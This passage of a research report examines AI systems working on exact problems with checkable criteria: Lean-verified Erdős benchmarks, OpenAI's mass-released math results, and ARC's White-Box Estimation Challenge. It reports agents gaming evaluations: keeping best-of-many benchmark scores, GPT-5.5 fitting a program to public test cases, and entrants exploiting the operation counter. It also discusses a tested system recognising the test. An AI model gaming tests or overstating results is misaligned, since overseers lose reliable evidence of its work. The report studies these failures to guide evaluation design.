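3. The kernel accepts the proof when it replays every step from scratch.

All this happens in a separate environment that the AI system cannot alter. If a proof passes, the formal statement is almost certainly true. Epoch AI assumes that Lean has some bugs but expects them to let a false proof through only very rarely.

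Comparator can't check whether the trusted copy faithfully states the original problem. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out "greater than 2" when writing the trusted copy, an AI system could disprove that version in one line, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. Comparator would correctly accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open.

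People therefore have to compare each formal statement with the original. Of the benchmark's 68 statements, 50 came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI systems wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. When the benchmark appeared, Epoch AI warned that these 18 might still contain errors and was looking for more experts to check them. The same check was needed in August 2026, when OpenAI published ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the Lean proofs removed the need to trust the model, but that a mathematician still had to confirm that the formal statements matched the open problems and judge whether the results mattered.

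A criterion of this kind can also reject work that mathematicians would want. If someone shows that an Erdős conjecture implies a famous unsolved problem, specialists may regard this as the best available answer for now, since it explains why nobody has found a proof, but the benchmark would count it as a failure. Similarly, one of the most useful known facts about ARC's no-coincidence conjecture is that refuting it would also prove that P and NP differ. An AI system that found only this fact would score zero under a rule that accepts only a proof or a disproof.

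### When the answer depends on the reading

Before Bloom made his selection, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in the same public library. The agent settled nine. Adamczewski and Bloom reviewed these results and found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. The agent had settled two of the three parts of a fifth problem and only a variant of a sixth.

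The seventh, problem 741, depends on the word "density". The density of a set of whole numbers is the value that the set's share of the numbers from 1 to N approaches as N grows. The even numbers, for example, have a density of one half. The share of numbers with an even number of digits never settles, because it is about 91% up to 99, 9% up to 999 and 91% again up to 9,999. This set has an upper density of about 91% and a lower density of about 9%, but no exact density.

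Part of problem 741 refers to density without specifying which kind. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the claim for lower density is still open. Bloom's website lists the problem as solved. No proof checker could have revealed the ambiguity, because each reading becomes a different formal statement, which the checker handles correctly.

Bloom had to make many such choices for the benchmark. When a problem could mean several things, he chose the version that best captured the "spirit" of the question, usually the hardest one. Another problem asks how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, but the benchmark's format allows only proof or disproof, so Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each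 number. A proof of any one would disprove the other two, so a single discovery could add three points to a score out of 68.

A formal proof may also fail to match the paper published with it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution, with a Lean proof, to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the paper's argument. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggested that its models might have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but readers can't rely on the Lean check as evidence that the paper's steps are right, which matters if other researchers want to use those steps for something else.

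### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of results from an unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts deal with 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions in special cases for another 27%. If those claims are right, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given.

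About 42% of the results, or roughly 156, have a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in these proofs matched the original problems. For some results this is easy to check. One of the most surprising results restricts where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero, and therefore how irregularly the primes are spaced. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function from Lean's library, which leaves little room for a mistake. A statement that needs many new definitions takes much longer to check, and an error in any of them could make it differ from the original problem.

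The remaining results have only a written argument. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the three belonged to a group of results without Lean proofs. OpenAI also corrected 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

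Specialists can find such errors, but they read slowly. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Unclear writing makes the job harder. A mathematician quoted in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

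People seem to have contributed very little beyond the problems. According to OpenAI, most results came from one prompt given to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The prompt told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. Some results did not follow this procedure, including the work on the zeta function, which people also edited to make it easier to read. Outsiders can't check how typical the procedure was, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. Even so, the results suggest that a capable system may need only an exact problem statement from people.

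Alignment researchers might benefit less from such a proof than mathematicians do. If an AI system proved or refuted the no-coincidence conjecture in Lean, ARC would still have to understand the proof to know how the result affected its plans, because the conjecture could be true or false for an unsatisfying reason.

### Alignment research with a score

The experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, come fairly close to these conditions, since the agents had an exact target and needed little else from people. (In ARC's scored contest of 2026, AI systems worked on a theoretical problem with an exact target.)

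But a benchmark score is much weaker evidence than a proof. A proof is just as good if an AI system finds it on the sixth attempt as on the first, whereas repeating a benchmark and keeping the best score inflates the result. Suppose a model behaves well on half of all prompts, and a benchmark measures this with 200 randomly chosen prompts. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 3.5 percentage points. An agent that takes ten such measurements and reports the best will overstate how often the model behaves well by about five points on average, even if the model hasn't improved. Most of the cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed took this form.

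A proof of an Erdős conjecture is what mathematicians wanted, provided the conjecture was stated faithfully, whereas a score on an honesty benchmark is only evidence of the honesty that alignment researchers want. The hidden second benchmark in these experiments guards against methods that exploit one particular test, but not a weakness that all the tests share.

Mathematicians run into similar trouble when they score open problems without requiring proofs. The HorizonMath benchmark includes problems that ask for an exact formula. For example, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on is exactly π²/6, or about 1.645. A program accepts a formula if its value matches a very precise numerical estimate. An AI system could pass by writing out the digits of the estimate, which explains nothing. Adamczewski and Bloom report that HorizonMath uses a language model to reject such answers, so its score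 still depends on an AI judge. Another benchmark had to drop two problems in July 2026 because its checking programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions.

These failures happened in a field where test writers knew exactly what they wanted. In HorizonMath, a string of digits was obviously not the kind of formula intended. With a benchmark for deception, it may take a long investigation to find out whether a method has made a model more honest or only better at passing that kind of test.

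### Research questions without a score

An exact problem can lack a machine-checkable criterion. For the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed problems from their own research that they had solved but never published. In the second round, the organisers gave ten such problems to four AI systems, and thirty experts refereed the 39 written proofs without knowing who had produced them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The referees could also judge novelty and clarity, and could ask for revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it. But Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the referees' verdicts are subjective and that the refereeing has to be repeated for every new system.

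*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes two case studies in which AI agents received much less guidance. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the research questions behind unpublished papers about AI. They did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

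Two cases are too few to show that the agents failed because nobody had told them what a good answer would look like. The judges also already had answers of their own, which may have made them harder to satisfy. GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the four models that solved none of the 68 Erdős conjectures, where the success criterion was very clear. Some of its difficulty with open-ended research may therefore come from a lack of ability that a better problem statement wouldn't fix. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same agents the same question with and without a success criterion.

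The agents' competence at engineering makes their failures harder to notice. Anyone can see when an AI system can't write working code, but if it runs every experiment correctly and then draws a conclusion that experts would reject, its supervisor has to know the subject well to catch the problem. The judges in these case studies had spent months on the same question, whereas alignment theorists will often have to judge answers to questions that nobody has studied before.

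OpenAI described a similar division of labour in its own research in *Research acceleration*, in September 2026. It said it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that "people still set our research priorities". OpenAI's record so far is therefore mostly evidence about work that people have already defined. This doesn't show that AI systems would choose priorities badly, since a company might keep that decision for people as a precaution.

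### Choosing what to work on

Adamczewski and Bloom end their paper by noting that their benchmark tests whether AI systems can solve problems, not whether they can find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out the statements of crucial lemmas, the intermediate results on the way to a theorem, is often much harder than proving them. Bloom's own role in the benchmark was choosing problems. AI systems had already translated 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences into Lean for another benchmark, but it is uncertain how many of those matter to mathematicians. So AI systems can already help to produce many precise statements, but the ability to tell which ones are worth working on is scarcer.

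AI systems may have begun to choose problems as well. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had itself posed some of the questions answered in OpenAI's October release. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of these questions, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, the published successes wouldn't show how many poor questions the model had also posed. Commenting on the release, thezvi wrote that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures, but expected this to change fairly soon.

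More direct evidence comes from the experiment in which nearly 1,000 agents formed their own hypotheses and often picked familiar topics. But those agents were looking for hypotheses they could test within weeks. A problem statement in alignment theory has to capture something people care about and can't yet define, and it may take years to find out whether it does.

A better test would have AI systems and alignment researchers each write problem statements for the same informal goal, such as detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. Without knowing who wrote which, other specialists would try to break each statement by finding a solution that satisfies its wording but misses its purpose. They could record how many statements they failed to break and how long the others took to break. AI systems could also help look for flaws.

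## 2026: a theory problem turned into a scored contest

In late May 2026 ARC opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest to predict a random neural network's average outputs from its weights. The task comes from ARC's matching sampling principle, the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can match sampling. A program scores the entries, and entrants may use AI systems as much as they like. The contest therefore directly tests giving AI systems an alignment theory problem with a success criterion that a program can check.

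ARC intended the contest partly as an experiment in using AI systems for its research. It wrote that it could now make progress on some of its core problems by "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics", which means repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that improve its score. AI systems were rapidly getting better at such work, and ARC wanted to be ready to use them. It wasn't sure it could learn anything general from strong entries written mostly by AI systems, but it thought the experiment was worthwhile. ARC noted that its earlier prizes had been for problems that were either more educational or less central to its agenda.

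### The task and the score

An entry is a program that receives the weights of a multilayer perceptron and returns the average value of every neuron in the last hidden layer, for inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. AIcrowd, the platform that runs the contest with ARC, computes the reference values by running each network on roughly a billion random inputs. Entrants have a fixed budget of arithmetic operations per network, enough to run it about 65,000 times. They may use sampling, because ARC wants whichever algorithm performs best, though it strongly expected the best algorithms to be mechanistic and to avoid sampling entirely.

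For each network, the score is

score = mean squared error × max(0.1, computation used / budget).

AIcrowd averages this over all the test networks, and lower is better. If a program exceeds its budget on a network, AIcrowd replaces its answer with zeros.

In *Everything we tried*, the participant 504aldo reported an entry with a squared error of 21.3 billionths that used 25.3% of the budget. Its score was 21.3 × 0.253, or about 5.4 billionths (5.4 × 10⁻⁹). A simple example program from ARC had an error of 3,930 billionths and used only 2.35% of the budget. The budget factor can't fall below 0.1, so this program scored 3,930 × 0.1, or 393 billionths. Without that lower limit, a program that did no calculation and always answered zero would get a perfect score.

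For plain sampling, the amount of computation makes almost no difference to the score. In the second round, sampling with the whole budget had an error of about 647 billionths. With a tenth of the samples, the error is ten times as large, but the second factor in the score falls to 0.1, so the score is still about 647 billionths. An entrant can improve on this only by learning more from each sample, using less computation for each run, or finding an alternative to sampling.

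The criterion works because AIcrowd can find the right answers by sampling, with about 15,000 times the computation an entrant may use. It would not work for the questions ARC eventually wants to answer, such as whether a capable AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. A billion runs might never produce that situation, and the system might recognise that it was being tested.

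### Three rounds

AIcrowd made the networks four times deeper for the second round (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026), then wider and shallower for the third (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | From 28 May | 18 June to 10 August | To 17 October |
| Width | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
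| Hidden layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Weights | 0.5 million | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Budget per network, in operations | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Prizes | None | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Computation that the official counter doesn't see | Charged by time | Charged by time | Banned |
| Strongest methods that entrants described | Cumulant propagation with trained corrections | Variants of sampling | Cumulant propagation (as of 10 September) |

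The warm-up went roughly as ARC had hoped. The leading entries seemed to be versions of ARC's cumulant propagation, with small trained networks added to refine the estimates. ARC then chose deeper networks for Phase 1 because its methods worked poorly on them, which left plenty of room for better ideas.

### Why sampling led Phase 1

Entrants found better ideas in Phase 1, but mostly about sampling. In these networks, doubling an input doubles every output, so an entrant can calculate the effect of an input's length exactly and only has to average over directions. Several teams replaced random directions with a fixed set that covers all directions very evenly. The set has 66,048 directions: 129 groups of 256 mutually perpendicular directions, plus their opposites. Lines from different groups always cross at the same angle, about 86 degrees.

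*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one such entry, which had an error of 242 billionths and a score of 155, about 4.2 times better than plain sampling. Other entries did better by leaving out neurons that almost never switch on and multiplying matrices with fewer operations.

jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed the entrants' write-ups with help from an AI system. The survey counts four teams that built the full set of 66,048 directions. It also describes a proof by one of them that, in an idealised model of a very wide network, no other fixed set of that size with non-negative weights could reduce the expected error by more than about 0.02%. Within three months of the opening, then, the contest had produced a theorem that nearly closes off one line of attack. But the theorem is about sampling, which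 ARC considers less interesting for its research.

Mechanistic methods did much worse in this round. Team Puffi submitted a sampling entry that scored 91 billionths and a sample-free entry that scored 1,653 billionths, about 2.6 times worse than plain sampling. The sample-free entry still reduced the error of third-order cumulant propagation by 77% on a matched set of networks, an advance that the leaderboard alone didn't show.

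The networks' shape explains much of this result. Wu and colleagues conjectured a limit on the relative error of cumulant propagation that grows as (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the order. Depth doesn't affect sampling in this way. The ratio L/n was 1/32 in the warm-up, 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 in Phase 2. For K = 3, the limit was therefore 64 times higher in Phase 1 than in the warm-up, and 512 times lower in Phase 2 than in Phase 1.

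The survey's compiler also measured how deep a network must be for plain sampling to match a simple analytic method, given the same amount of computation. With 256 neurons per layer, the two were about equally accurate on a typical network at 32 layers. With 1,024 neurons per layer, the analytic method stayed ahead until the networks had at least 48 layers, compared with the 16 used in Phase 2.

AIcrowd said openly that the change was meant to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. An entrant who had spent the summer on sampling might reasonably feel that the organisers had changed the test to suit the answer they wanted. The scoring formula was the same, but the width and depth set in the problem statement had determined which kind of research would score well. ARC had apparently not known in June how to choose them. Running a round was a quick way to find out, since it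 took less than two months and produced dozens of write-ups.

Phase 1 is also some evidence against ARC's expectation that mechanistic methods would win. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), ARC maintained that cumulant propagation would probably beat evenly spread sampling in the long run. Its most promising idea was to use more computation on the directions in which a layer's values vary most, because a few directions account for more and more of the variation as networks get deeper. A gap of 2.6 times at one shape can't refute the matching sampling principle, because the principle allows the mechanistic method to take longer than sampling by a constant factor.

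### A second prize that people judge

The formula doesn't measure whether a method is mechanistic, because ARC has no definition of "mechanistic" that a program could apply. ARC therefore added a prize for the best algorithmic contribution, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, which it awards by judgement. According to ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), it goes to the method that most improves ARC's understanding of how to estimate random networks from their weights. ARC gives less credit for heavy use of sampling, finely tuned constants, careful performance engineering and AI-written code that nobody can decipher.

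The score still affects this prize, because ARC planned to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries, perhaps the top ten, and look for the one whose new mechanistic ideas had improved performance most. This saves the judges from reading every write-up, but it works well only if good ideas also produce good scores. In Phase 1, an entry with a strong mechanistic idea could easily have ranked low.

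ARC also required entrants to disclose how much of the code and text an AI system had written. If they weren't sure why their code worked, they had to label the explanation as a guess, for example by writing that an AI system had supplied it and nobody had checked it. ARC warned that it might skip a write-up if it noticed doubtful claims presented as fact.

### Gaming the count of operations

To compare methods fairly, AIcrowd has to count the computation each program uses. Its software counter, flopscope, assigns an amount of computation to each type of operation. When the contest opened, ARC warned that entrants could hack the counter in ways that would be unmistakable once pointed out, and made entrants responsible for avoiding such hacks. Entrants soon found many less obvious gaps in the counter.

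Some of the early problems were simple mistakes. During the warm-up, a preliminary check rejected valid entries because it used an old limit of 10 billion operations instead of 68 billion, according to AIcrowd's *Feedback & Suggestions*. The contest's documents were also inconsistent about the score. One described it as pure error, so an entrant had to ask whether saving computation counted, and one version of the contest page gives the minimum factor as 0.5 instead of 0.1.

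The problems in Phase 1 were more serious. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026), the counter undercounted some operations, and work done outside it could count for less than the same work done inside. Many entries took advantage of the undercounting, and some entrants built programs to move work outside the counter. AIcrowd increased the counts, restricted the hardware that entrants' own code could use, and regraded the affected entries. One participant estimated that the hardware restriction alone made the best score about six times worse, and that outside work was still undercounted.

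Before Phase 1 closed, two entries led the public leaderboard with scores of about 0.1 and 1.5 billionths. Their errors were lower than any published technique could explain. Both entries disappeared from the leaderboard after AIcrowd's final rescoring in August, and the survey found no public account of how they worked.

Some entrants also fitted their programs to the 50 public test networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every hidden network but varying amounts on the public ones, which was very unlikely to happen by chance. AIcrowd allowed this, but made it pointless by deciding the prizes on newly generated networks. This defence is easy when the problem is about random networks, because AIcrowd can generate as many new tests as it needs from the same distribution. It isn't available for an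 honesty benchmark, where people have to write the test questions.

AIcrowd could not settle every case by correcting the amount of computation counted for an operation. When a participant showed that one technique was heavily undercounted, AIcrowd reproduced the result but left the count unchanged. The counter couldn't distinguish the technique from ordinary work, so a higher count would have penalised entrants who weren't using it. For Phase 2, AIcrowd banned all computation outside the counter and backed the ban with automated checks and, if necessary, a human reviewer. Participants still reported more than a dozen suspected counting errors in that round. AIcrowd planned to fix some of them and regrade the entries before teams chose their final ones.

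The formula could fit on one line, but it depended on a price list that AIcrowd was still correcting after four months. Entrants found many of the flaws, and some also wrote fixes. AIcrowd encouraged this with awards of $500 to $5,000 for useful contributions, and promised in Phase 1 that finding a gap would not by itself disqualify anyone. Entrants played a role similar to the breaker's in ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge, except that they were attacking the success criterion.

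### What two entrants left to AI systems

Two participants described in detail how much AI systems did for them. AIcrowd's grader measured their scores, but their own accounts are the only evidence of how much of the work the AI systems did.

The first, who uses the name violeta, reported that AI systems did almost all of the research, idea generation and experiments. In the warm-up, violeta had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 repeatedly improve a program, starting from ARC's published third-order method. When the score suddenly got much better, violeta was suspicious and asked a different AI model to check the work. That model found that GPT-5.5 had fitted the program to the public test cases. Violeta then banned the practice and added regular checks.

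In Phase 1, Anthropic's Claude Fable directed the GPT agents and decided to generate its own test cases. Violeta couldn't tell whether Claude had a legitimate reason, and banned using such cases to measure progress. As jamesrahenry notes, violeta later published 69 rejected ideas with the measurements that ruled them out, and disclosed that three of the scripts used to judge them contained a statistical error, which had reversed at least one verdict.

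The other participant, 504aldo, worked alone in Phase 2. Claude wrote every line of the program and the scripts for testing it, as well as the research log. According to 504aldo, the human contribution was to choose the directions, run the experiments, read the results and decide what to submit. The score fell from 393 to 5.4 billionths (from 3.93 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.40 × 10⁻⁹) in about a dozen versions, of which these were the main steps:

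| What changed | Squared error (billionths) | Share of budget | Score (billionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's example program, which tracks averages and covariances | 3,930 | 2.35%, counted as 10% | 393 |
| Third-order cumulants, in a compressed form | 44.6 | 49.9% | 22.2 |
| A cheap substitute for fourth-order cumulants | 22.6 | 49.2% | 11.1 |
| Smaller corrections, and stronger compression of information from early layers | 21.3 | 36.7% | 7.8 |
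| Faster matrix multiplication and other savings | 21.3 | 25.3% | 5.4 |

The first big improvement came from making ARC's existing algorithm fit within the budget. As published, the third-order method would have used 3.7 times the budget for networks of this shape. 504aldo and Claude rearranged the calculation, and much of the resulting saving involved no loss of accuracy.

The second improvement is closer to a discovery. Fourth-order cumulants took too much compute to track, but 504aldo found that their most important part was nearly proportional to the covariances, with one constant for each layer. Multiplying the covariances by that constant halved the error with almost no extra compute. Nobody knows why the relation holds, though Claude offered an explanation that 504aldo labelled as unchecked. The example fits ARC's doubt about what it could learn from AI-written entries, since the relation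 may be a clue about how random networks behave but is still unexplained.

The last step cut the score by almost a third but left the error unchanged, and it involved no new idea about networks. After 504aldo published the code, another participant changed one number in it, which controls how finely the program divides matrices before multiplying them. The change improved the score by about 3.5% and moved the participant up fourteen places. According to a reply under the post, at least 13 other accounts submitted the program unchanged.

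504aldo also published a list of 24 failed ideas, each with a measurement and a suspected reason, and a 25th entry that sums them up. The list includes dropping information from early layers, training a small model to correct the final estimates, and reading roughly 25 research papers, none of which contained a usable method. The sampling techniques that won Phase 1 were about 200 times worse than 504aldo's program on the Phase 2 networks.

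Other participants could check some of these claims. One tested the relation between covariances and fourth-order cumulants in a different program and found that it held almost exactly in the first layer but faded with depth, the opposite of what 504aldo had reported. The two had measured different quantities. The exchange also showed that 504aldo had confused two versions of the measurement in the write-up, which 504aldo then corrected.

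In both accounts, AI systems improved a method that people had invented, working toward a target that people had written. The accounts don't show how much of the progress depended on AI, because neither participant tried the same work without it. In violeta's case, the most important error arose because GPT-5.5 did what the score rewarded. Another AI model diagnosed the error, but violeta caught it, and only because the improvement was so sudden. If a model had fitted the public tests gradually, the error might have gone unnoticed until AIcrowd ran the program on fresh networks.

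The participant andrei_bulzan, who reported using billions of tokens of AI output and never editing a line of code by hand, suggested that teams might have arrived at similar designs because they consulted similar AI models. If so, the fact that four teams built the same set of directions is weaker evidence that it is the natural solution than it would be if they had worked independently.

### Why ARC did not use trained networks

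ARC ultimately cares about trained networks, because random ones do nothing that anyone needs to make safe. Several participants wanted a contest on trained networks, and one asked for a second leaderboard. ARC replied that such a contest would be harder to design. Once the organisers specify exactly how they produce the trained networks, entrants can produce thousands of their own, measure their average outputs, and train a predictor to estimate the average output directly from a network's weights. They would do this before submitting, so the computation wouldn't count against their budget. A mechanistic method would struggle to beat such a predictor.

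This would be specification gaming without breaking any rule, since the predictor would score well but ARC would learn nothing about how to analyse a network. One commenter had already built something similar, a transformer that was faster than sampling at recovering text strings a small network had memorised.

The rules allow the same approach with random networks, but it hasn't worked nearly as well there. In Phase 1, the participant keenanpepper trained a predictor on about 499,000 random networks, and it scored about 1,950 billionths, three times worse than plain sampling. Trained corrections worked better when added to another method. In one entry, a small network trained offline reduced the error by 17 to 19%. Predictors probably do worse on random networks because these share only the distribution their weights come from, while networks trained on the same task have a lot in common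 for a predictor to learn.

ARC might keep its training procedure secret so that entrants couldn't imitate it. But then outsiders would lose the precise description of the problem, and they might have to guess what kinds of structure their methods should handle. ARC could also try to count the computation entrants use beforehand, but AIcrowd can't monitor it.

ARC also began with random networks because it believes that trained networks contain all the disorder of random ones, plus structure from training. Researchers who study trained networks often reach a point where they can only describe the rest of a calculation as messy, and they can't tell whether something important is happening there. If they had good methods for random networks, they could concentrate on what training adds. ARC also wants to know soon whether an adequate method for random networks exists, because it would give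 up on the project if none does.

The contest therefore has a clean criterion partly because it leaves out the harder step in ARC's plan, following a network through training. ARC describes the success of this step as a bet, and has said that its evidence is mainly examples that seem to work, a lack of convincing counterexamples, and philosophical argument.

### The last known standings

When Phase 1 closed, an entry by ednacob led the public leaderboard of 18 August 2026 with a score of 18.45 billionths. Its error was about a fifth of that of the evenly spread directions, and lower than the theorem about fixed sets allows. It must therefore have used something other than a fixed set, perhaps a method that adapts to each network, but no public description of it had appeared. The ranking is provisional because AIcrowd will award the prizes on fresh networks.

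The last dated standings for Phase 2 come from 504aldo's post of 10 September. The leader, marius_binner, had an error of 17.1 billionths and used 15.8% of the budget, for a score of about 2.7. Plain sampling would have scored about 1,200. 504aldo was tenth of 139. Mechanistic methods were far ahead of sampling on the networks that AIcrowd had chosen to suit them. The leader had not explained the winning program, and 504aldo could not work out how the top entries handled information from early layers with so little compute.

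Phase 2 closed on 17 October, and a participant said AIcrowd would announce the winners on 15 November. Neither ARC nor AIcrowd appears to have published the final results. AIcrowd has promised a report with the final leaderboard and a classification of the methods, and planned a workshop at NeurIPS in December.

ARC has also not reported what it learned from AI-written entries beyond a short comment after the warm-up. It said then that AI systems had apparently helped produce many of the best entries, but it knew little about how much they had done. It hoped to learn more from the write-ups in later rounds.
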